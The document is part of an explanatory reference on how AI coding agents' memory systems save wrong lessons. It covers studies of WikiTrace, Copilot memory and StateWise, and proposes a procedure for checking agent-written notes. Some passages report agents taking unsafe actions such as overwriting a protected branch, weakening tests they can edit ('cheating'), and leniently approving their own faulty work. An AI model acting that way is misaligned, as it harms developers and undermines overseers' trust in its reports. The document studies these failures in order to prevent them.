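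An example from ALFWorld, the simulated household, shows how this could help. The task was to look at a vase under a desk lamp. Under a rule in ExpeL, another memory system, such a task ends once the lamp is on and the object is beside it. The agent turned on the lamp next to the vase and declared the task finished, but it had failed.

One of the runs used to derive that rule contradicted it. The lamp was on from the fourth turn, with a pencil lying beside it, but the task didn't end until the agent picked up the pencil on the eighth turn. An agent that opened this record could have seen that it had to hold the object.

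### How often a wrong lesson was to blame

The same researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to assign a cause to each of 355 failures from five memory systems, including WikiTrace. All the failures were on tasks that the agent reliably solved without memory.

| Cause | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The lesson was wrong | 70 | 20% |
| The agent used a sound lesson outside its scope | 41 | 12% |
| The agent misread or stretched a sound lesson | 45 | 13% |
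| The agent followed a sound lesson but missed a better one | 28 | 8% |
| No link to memory | 171 | 48% |

Memory therefore contributed to 52% of the failures, and the rest may be ordinary variation between runs. Wrong lessons were the most common cause linked to memory, so they look more important here than in *VibeMemBench*. But agents misapplied or misread sound lessons in 86 cases, more than the 70 with wrong lessons. "Wrong" lessons here also include any false statement about the environment, as well as misattributed causes.

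How a system writes lessons seems to greatly affect how often wrong ones cause failures. Wrong lessons caused 31 of ExpeL's 101 failures but only 2 of Agent Workflow Memory's 68. ExpeL writes general rules, while Agent Workflow Memory stores procedures from successful runs, which are less likely to contain a false generalisation.

### What the links added

To measure the value of the links, the researchers gave another agent the same lessons without the past runs. Among tasks that the agent usually solved without memory, it failed 6.5% with the lessons alone and 4.5% with WikiTrace. In an average trial, failures fell from 39 to 26 among 649 tasks.

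Rerunning the agent with no memory gave a failure rate of 9.7% on the same tasks, so the lessons alone caused no net increase in failures, although some lessons still did harm. The overall average score rose from 79.5 without memory to 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with WikiTrace. Each task cost 1.17 times as much with WikiTrace as with the lessons alone.

Some of the improvement may have come from the instructions rather than the records of past runs. In the three text-based worlds, the agent opened a past run in 22% of its attempts at easy tasks and 44% at hard ones. But WikiTrace also did better in attempts where the agent did not open a past run, and in those attempts the agent reported using 19–28% fewer lessons. Being told when to doubt a lesson may have made the agent more selective.

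The records helped most when the agent was already stuck. When a blocked action made the agent look for a specific fact, WikiTrace scored 17.3 points higher than the lessons alone. When nothing had gone wrong before the agent looked back at the records, the lead was 3.7 points. Looking back at an old run changed the agent's plan 43% of the time.

In ScienceWorld and PlanCraft, a crafting game based on Minecraft, agents did better with lessons from failed runs alone than with lessons from successful runs alone. But with only the failure lessons and no links, they failed 9.3% of the PlanCraft tasks and 9.4% of the ScienceWorld tasks that they usually solved. Adding links lowered the rate to 7.1% in PlanCraft but only to 8.9% in ScienceWorld.

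A link also can't supply evidence that the original run never collected. In the PDF example, the trajectory seems to confirm the note. A careful reader might notice that the tests passed only once with the old library, but would still need to rerun them. A link makes it easier to catch the mistake in the rule to run every test one at a time, because the trajectory shows that only two tests shared a file.

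### Checking a memory against the code

GitHub Copilot backs each stored fact about a project with citations to the supporting lines of code. In GitHub's example, a version number must match in three files because a mismatch can break the connection between the parts or cause subtle bugs. The memory cites the line in each file and gives the reason in a separate field.

At the start of a session, the system adds the project's most recent memories to the prompt. It instructs the agent to open the cited lines before using a memory. If the code contradicts the memory, the agent should save a corrected version. If the memory is accurate and useful, the agent should save it again with a new date.

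GitHub tested this by giving projects false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or missing lines. It reports that agents checked the citations, found the contradictions and corrected the memories in every test case, but it doesn't give the number of cases. The errors were also relatively easy to find because the code contradicted the memories. A plausible false explanation that cited the right lines would have been a harder test.

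Copilot also deletes old memories. GitHub (2026) announced in January that memories would expire after 28 days, and the limit was the same in March, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026). In GitHub's current documentation, the limit now applies only to unused memories, and the timer may restart whenever Copilot successfully checks and uses one.

The newer expiry rule keeps useful facts for longer, but it could also preserve a bad lesson that agents use often. An overbroad lesson with valid citations might never expire. Project owners can delete it or switch the feature off (GitHub, *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion scope and the Copilot CLI*, 2026).

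### Why a citation can't establish a cause

A citation can show what the code contains, but a claim about a cause depends on what would have happened otherwise, which neither a citation nor a finished log can show. In the version-number example, an agent can confirm that all three files contain the same number, but someone has to change one of the numbers and run the software to find out whether a mismatch would break anything.

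A wrong lesson can create the code that appears to support it. Suppose the agent that blamed the new PDF library changes a line in a settings file so that the project always installs the old version, then cites that line in its memory. Later agents that check the citation will find the line, but it is there only because of the mistaken lesson. The memory's field for a reason may also preserve a guess, as with the comments in Chakrabarti's experiment.

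Citations work much better for facts that go out of date. The March note about two invoice tests could cite the lines where both tests name the temporary file. Once a developer changes those lines, the next agent can see that they no longer support the note and correct it.

According to an older version of GitHub's documentation, Copilot uses a memory only if the code behind it still exists. The conclusion drawn from that code may still be wrong, so GitHub's March announcement went too far in claiming that, because of this check, "stale or inaccurate context is never used".

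### Correcting a wrong record instead of deleting it

Deleting a memory that a check has shown to be wrong can prevent many dangerous actions but leave the agent without information it needs, as Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *StateWise*. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol 150 coding cases, 25 of which required it to stop instead of acting. In each case, they changed or removed one record in memory and kept everything else the same.

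| Record in memory | Correct and safe outcomes | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 0% |
| Wrong | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Deleted | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| Wrong at first, then checked and corrected by StateWise | 93.3% | 0% |

In one example, a project doesn't allow anyone to overwrite a protected branch of its code, but the agent's memory wrongly lists the branch as unprotected, so the agent proposes to overwrite it. StateWise pauses the action and tests which records influenced it by changing or removing one record at a time and asking for a new plan. It then checks the branch's actual status, corrects the record and has the agent plan again. The agent now proposes to open a pull request.

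StateWise checks facts about the project with read-only commands. If the answer depends on what the developer wants, it asks the developer. It saves each correction with the evidence and the old value, and limits the correction to situations the evidence covers. If it can't settle an important fact, it stops the action.

StateWise's other checks must have contributed to the 93.3% result along with the corrected record, because StateWise did better than an agent that had the correct record from the start. Deleting the record was also harmful because the tasks depended on it, and deleting a needless rule might do no harm. Still, the result fits Mehtiyev and colleagues' finding that an agent worked faster with a corrected test command than with the command deleted.

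Telling an agent to look for current information helped less. In a separate comparison in which the records were wrong, Peng and colleagues told the agent to inspect the project and refresh what it knew. The agent did so in 105 of 150 cases, and 42.0% of all 150 ended correctly and safely, compared with 88.7% for StateWise. This is a reason for caution about Copilot's check, which also relies on the agent following an instruction.

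Corrections continued to help in later tasks. Peng and colleagues ran 32 sequences of four tasks and reset everything except the memory between tasks. After StateWise had a chance to correct the record in the first task, the agent completed 92.7% of the later tasks correctly and safely. It completed 1.0% when the wrong record stayed in place and none when it had no memory.

The same researchers looked for similar problems in 100 real coding sessions. They found 40 possible cases of an agent continuing to rely on old information despite evidence that it no longer applied, followed by a failure, a user correction or an unsafe change. A model first identified the cases, and most came from one family of agents. The audit doesn't show how many of the old facts came from saved memory rather than from earlier in the same conversation.

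### What ordinary projects may lack

FGSE needs a reliable verifier and enough similar tasks to test a lesson. Most software projects have tests, but those tests may fail at random or miss the behaviour that matters. If the agent can edit them, as in Liang and colleagues' experiments, a lesson that leads it to weaken tests could appear to help. Lessons from serious accidents are even harder to test, because a company that has lost its database once doesn't have eight similar losses to use as target tasks. It would have to build simulations.

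WikiTrace needs the original trajectories and an accurate record of whether each run succeeded. Claude Code deletes old transcripts by default, so most of the links to them would soon break. WikiTrace also loads every lesson at the start of a session. In the experiments, each memory came from at most 54 runs, with up to three lessons per run. At that rate, a project with 1,000 recorded runs could have 3,000 lessons, too many to load comfortably. The researchers leave searching such a large memory for later work.

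Copilot's citations must point to something in the project's code. Many lessons from production accidents concern things outside the code, such as what a login token can delete or how long a hosting company keeps backups. At PocketOS, the most important facts were in Railway's systems and settings, so a citation to PocketOS's own code couldn't have confirmed them.

StateWise needs a description of which records can affect which actions, a safe way to check each kind of fact, and a developer who can answer questions about intentions. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, simulated developers answered these questions, and each case had one faulty record. A real project may have several wrong notes that support one another, and the developer who knew why they were written may have left.

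## A procedure for reviewing lessons written by agents

Most teams have neither a set of trial tasks nor a memory system that links every lesson to its source, but they can still check a lesson with a text file and a test runner. The procedure below is this reference's proposal. Researchers have tested several of its steps on agents, but nobody has tested the whole procedure.

1. Decide whether there is anything worth saving.
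2. Write down what happened separately from the explanation, and list at least two possible causes.
3. Run a test that would come out differently depending on the cause.
4. Limit the lesson to the situations that the evidence covers.
5. If a program can enforce the rule, use the program instead of a note.
6. Have a fresh session look for faults in the record.
7. Set a date or event for review. If the team withdraws the note, check the later notes that depend on it.

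### One pass after a random failure

In an invented example, a test in the online shop places an order and then checks the outbox for a confirmation email. A background program writes the email. The test fails in 10% of runs because the outbox is empty. An agent adds a two-second delay before the check, runs the test once and sees it pass. It then writes this lesson: "Fixed a race condition in the order email test. Add a delay when a test fails at random." A race condition is a bug in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first.

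The pass is very weak evidence. If the delay did nothing, the test would still have passed 90% of the time. Suppose the agent thought beforehand that the delay was equally likely to work or to do nothing, and that a working fix always passes. After one pass, the probability that the delay works is

0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 52.6%

A useless fix has a 0.9<sup>*n*</sup> chance of passing *n* times in a row, so it takes 29 passes to bring that chance below 5% (it is 5.2% after 28 and 4.7% after 29). Those 29 passes raise the agent's estimate that the delay works from 50% to 95.5%. If the agent had started at 20%, they would raise it to 84%.

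Trying many fixes weakens this evidence. If an agent tries five useless fixes and runs the test 29 times after each, there is a 21% chance that the test passes all 29 runs for at least one of them. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes a repair that went through a timeout fix, an API fix and a race-condition fix before the test passed. A lesson written at that point could easily credit the last change, regardless of which one had worked.

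### How often real tests fail

A flaky test can both pass and fail on the same code. A 10% failure rate is realistic for such tests. For *Taming Timeout Flakiness* (2024), Berndt, Baltes and Bach ran more than 650 groups of tests for SAP's HANA database at least 100 times each. In three versions of the code, 65–78% of the flaky groups failed in at most a fifth of their runs.

Many flaky tests fail much less often. In *A Study on the Lifecycle of Flaky Tests*, Lam, Muşlu and colleagues (2020) reran 637 flaky tests from three Microsoft projects 500 times each, and only 119 of them both passed and failed. The table shows the median failure rate of those 119 tests by project, and how many passes in a row would have less than a 5% chance of happening if the fix did nothing.

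| Tests | Failure rate | Passes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft database project | 29.4% | 9 |
| The order email test | 10% | 29 |
| Microsoft monitoring project | 0.6% | 498 |
| Microsoft engineering infrastructure project | 0.2% | 1,497 |

The last rate is very rough because it comes from three tests that each failed once.

An agent therefore has to run the unchanged test many times to estimate its failure rate before it can judge a fix. A test that passes 100 times out of 100 could still fail in up to about 3% of runs. *FlakyGuard* (Li, Behrang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Uber that runs a flaky test 1,000 times to reproduce the failure and another 1,000 times to check a repair. The system still reproduced failures in only 71.6% of 1,115 flaky tests.

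The calculation also assumes that runs are independent. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021) found that problems with the test machines often made every run on one machine fail for a short period. Twenty-nine passes in quick succession on one machine may therefore be much weaker evidence than 29 spread over several machines and hours.

### Removing the delay

Suppose the order email test passes 29 times with the delay. The delay may have worked, or something else may have changed, such as the load on the machine. To check, the agent removes the delay and runs the test 29 more times. If the original problem is still there, the chance of at least one failure in those runs is 95%. If the test never fails, the agent has no good reason to credit the delay. Alternating runs with and without the delay is better, because both versions then run under the same conditions.

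Lam and colleagues tried something similar on five real fixes in which developers had lengthened a wait. They shortened each wait in steps and ran the test 100 times at each setting. One test began to fail again in 73% of runs once the wait was short enough. The other four never failed, even with waits far below the developers' new values. The developers had explicitly described the longer wait as the fix for at least three of those four. Some of the four may fail too rarely for 100 runs to show it, but the evidence still doesn't support the developers' explanation.

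Agents often skip this comparison. In *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) reran agents' own checks on the original faulty code and found that 46.0% of the passing checks gave no information about the bug, typically because they also passed without the fix. In 23.8% of ordinary runs, the agent finished with no better evidence than such checks. Telling agents the result of the rerun lowered this share by 7.8 percentage points compared with a general reminder to consider their evidence. Doing so didn't detectably improve the repairs, and with a second model it had no detectable effect beyond that of the reminder.

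### Testing the cause as well as the fix

If failures do return without the delay, the delay makes a difference, but the agent still hasn't shown why. The test may read the outbox before the background program has written the email. Or another test may empty the outbox at the wrong moment, and the delay may happen to keep the two tests from interfering.

Running the test alone checks the second explanation. In the example, the test still fails in 4 of 40 runs, so another test can't be the whole cause.

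To check the first explanation, the agent can use a method that Rafi, Sumon and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Dataset of Reproducible Flaky-Test Failures*. They inserted a pause where they suspected a timing problem and lengthened it until the test failed in all ten runs. In one example, the test compares two outputs that each include the current time to the nearest second. It passes if the program writes both within the same second, and always fails with a two-second pause between them. The developers fixed the test by making it ignore the time, so it now passes with or without the pause.

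The agent adds a three-second pause to the program that writes the email. The test now fails all ten runs, even with the agent's two-second delay, so the delay had only made the race less likely to cause a failure. The agent replaces the delay with a loop that waits up to ten seconds for the email. The test then passes all ten runs with the pause still in place, and the agent removes the pause.

A long enough pause can break almost any test that depends on timing, so this result alone would show only that the race could cause failures. The evidence that it caused the earlier failure is stronger here because the test fails with the same empty outbox and the agent has ruled out the main alternative.

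### The record to keep

The record starts as a guess and changes as the results come in. Once the agent has finished its tests, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Observed | The outbox was empty in 10 of 100 runs. With a two-second delay, 0 of 29 runs failed. Without it, 3 of 29 failed. |
| Known at the time | When the agent added the delay, it knew only that the outbox was empty. |
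| Possible causes | The test reads the outbox too early, or another test empties it. |
| Test that separates them | Alone, the test failed in 4 of 40 runs. With the email paused for three seconds, it failed in 10 of 10. |
| Scope | Tests that read the order outbox |
| Evidence | The code change and a saved log of the runs |
| Status | Confirmed |
| Review | When someone changes how the shop sends email |
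| Notes loaded | None |

"Confirmed" should mean that the separating test came out as the explanation predicted, so a reviewer's agreement isn't enough. The agent should also copy the log somewhere that will outlast the session transcript.

The original note told agents to add a delay to any test that fails at random, but the evidence covers only tests that read the outbox. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes a way to apply such limits, used in a code review system at the company GA technologies, where every rule has a trigger that states when it applies. The agent reads all the triggers and opens only the rules it judges relevant.

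### When to save nothing

An agent should usually not save a lesson from a single failure that disappears on a rerun. *A Survey on How Test Flakiness Affects Developers* (2022) cites a Google figure that 84% of changes from pass to fail involved a flaky test. Agents may make flaky tests more common. In *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), an automatic check flagged an average of 43.5% of agents' tests as possibly flaky, compared with 30.1% of human-written ones.

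The failure may still deserve a bug report, because about 12% of the fixes that Lam and colleagues studied changed the program, either alone or along with the test. A bug report records the failure without being loaded as guidance in later sessions. Microsoft's system files one automatically and then ignores that test's failures for only 30 days by default, so that developers can't ignore the problem indefinitely.

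A note is also unnecessary if the repaired code already shows a later agent what to do. The order email test now contains the loop that waits for the email, so the full record can go in a history file like UT Austin's. If the agent can't test its explanation, it should save the observation without advice, or save nothing if investigating again would take little effort.

### Replacing a written rule with an enforced one

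If a program can check a confirmed rule, the team should use one to check it. For example, tests that run at the same time can overwrite each other's environment variables, which are settings shared by the whole program. A note could warn agents about this, but the system that Li and colleagues describe used a Go function that restores the variable after the test and prevents the test from running in parallel. In the online shop, the team could let tests read the outbox only through a function that waits for the email.

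Permission limits are better than warnings in a prompt for actions that the team can't undo, such as deleting live data. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, notes that a warning in a prompt doesn't remove any of an agent's capabilities. A review has the same weakness if the agent can still act after the reviewer rejects its plan.

The team can add a permission limit before anyone knows what caused an accident, because the limit works whatever the cause. A new test usually depends on the diagnosis. If the diagnosis is wrong, the test may block correct code, so the team should confirm the cause before adding one. Written rules still make sense for decisions that require judgment, such as whether a failing test or the code it checks is wrong.

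### Tracing notes that depend on a withdrawn one

Suppose another session followed the first note before anyone checked it, added a delay to a payment test and wrote, "Payment tests need a three-second delay." The second note would still need correcting after someone corrected the first.

For this reason, the harness should record which notes each session loaded. When the team withdraws a note, it can then search for every later note from a session that had loaded it. The team marks those notes as guesses again, stops counting runs made under the withdrawn note as evidence for them, and retests them. It also has to check the code, because deleting both notes won't remove the delay from the payment test. If one of the later notes also turns out to be wrong, the team repeats the search for notes from sessions that had loaded that one.

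A session may load a note without using it, so the search will find some sound notes. Deleting every note it finds would lose useful information. Jarmak recommends keeping an unaltered record of what happened and deriving memory from it, so that a team can rebuild its notes.

### A model reviewing its own lesson

The agent that wrote a lesson is the easiest reviewer to find, but it may be too lenient. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models rated their own code changes. When a model saw the change in a new conversation, it rated a working change above a failing one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when it rated the change in the turn after writing it, and to 89% in the same turn. More reasoning didn't reliably help. Telling the model it had written the code didn't cause the bias, so the structure of the conversation seems to matter more than the label.

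Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a related experiment in which models explicitly corrected their own false claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the claims were presented as coming from a user, a tool or memory.

Models also differ greatly in how well they review themselves. In *Articulate but Wrong* (2026), models updated old code and then judged whether it still behaved the same way. They approved 83 of the 262 updates that had changed the code's behaviour. Five models missed almost none of their own errors, while five others missed between 20% and 100%. A model that made few errors wasn't necessarily good at finding them. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Codex benefited from reviewing its own draft but Claude didn't, possibly because Claude had already checked more of its work while writing.

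Reviewing in a fresh session is a sensible precaution, but the evidence for it is mixed. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing. On a combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms, reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6%, single reviews in the original session 27.1%, and second reviews in that session 21.7%. Only the difference between the fresh session and the second review was statistically clear. The fresh session found 27% of the errors.

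Using a different model as the reviewer doesn't guarantee a fair review either. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) had three agents score 117 research papers written by agents. Some reviewers were much harsher than others towards every author, and this affected the scores more than any preference for their own work. A team that switches models could therefore replace a biased reviewer with one that approves almost everything.

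None of these studies tested reviews of lessons about failures. The safest procedure to infer from them is to give a fresh session the record and the evidence, without the conversation in which the lesson was written, and ask it for another cause that fits the observations. The reviewer can send the lesson back for more testing, but only a test result should change its status to confirmed.

### How well tested each check is

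| Check | Basis | Main evidence or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the agent to save nothing | Tested on agents | Nakayashiki's neutral instruction allowed this and reduced bad choices, but also changed the wording |
| Record what was known at the time | Tested on agents; research with people | A similar instruction helped less in Nakayashiki's experiment |
| List two causes | Research with people | After the Hamilton accident, AECL investigated only hardware |
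| Remove the fix and rerun | Tested on agents | Xu and Wu found better evidence but no clear gain in repairs |
| Limit the scope | Tested on agents | Narrowing lessons slightly reduced the harmful ones that FGSE saved |
| Link to the evidence | Tested on agents | Agents failed less often with WikiTrace's links |
| Label guesses | Inference | An early comment format of Chakrabarti's that did this performed poorly |
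| Set a review date or event | Inference | GitHub and Microsoft use time limits, but their effect on wrong lessons is unknown |
| Enforce the rule | Tested on agents | Read-only test files reduced cheating |
| Use a fresh reviewer | Tested on agents | Results are mixed and don't cover lessons |
| Trace dependent notes | Inference | Researchers have traced lessons' ancestry but haven't tested this repair |

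### What the procedure costs

If the order email test takes five seconds, the 58 runs with and without the delay take about five minutes. If the failure appears only in a full suite that takes 20 minutes, the same number of runs takes about 19 hours. At a failure rate of 0.2%, the comparison would need nearly 3,000 runs.

*A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) recommends a few reruns for each routine change, more in nightly runs, and the most before a release or for tests with a history of random failures. An agent could similarly save a lesson as a guess and leave the reruns to a nightly job. Other sessions should not rely on the guess until that job has run.

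Memory's average benefit on ordinary coding tasks seems to be small, so a team that applied every step to every note could easily put in more effort than the notes are worth. The full procedure is most worthwhile for rules that every session loads and for rules about production systems. For a note that affects one test, it may be enough to record the observation, label the explanation as a guess and delete it on the review date if nobody has confirmed it.
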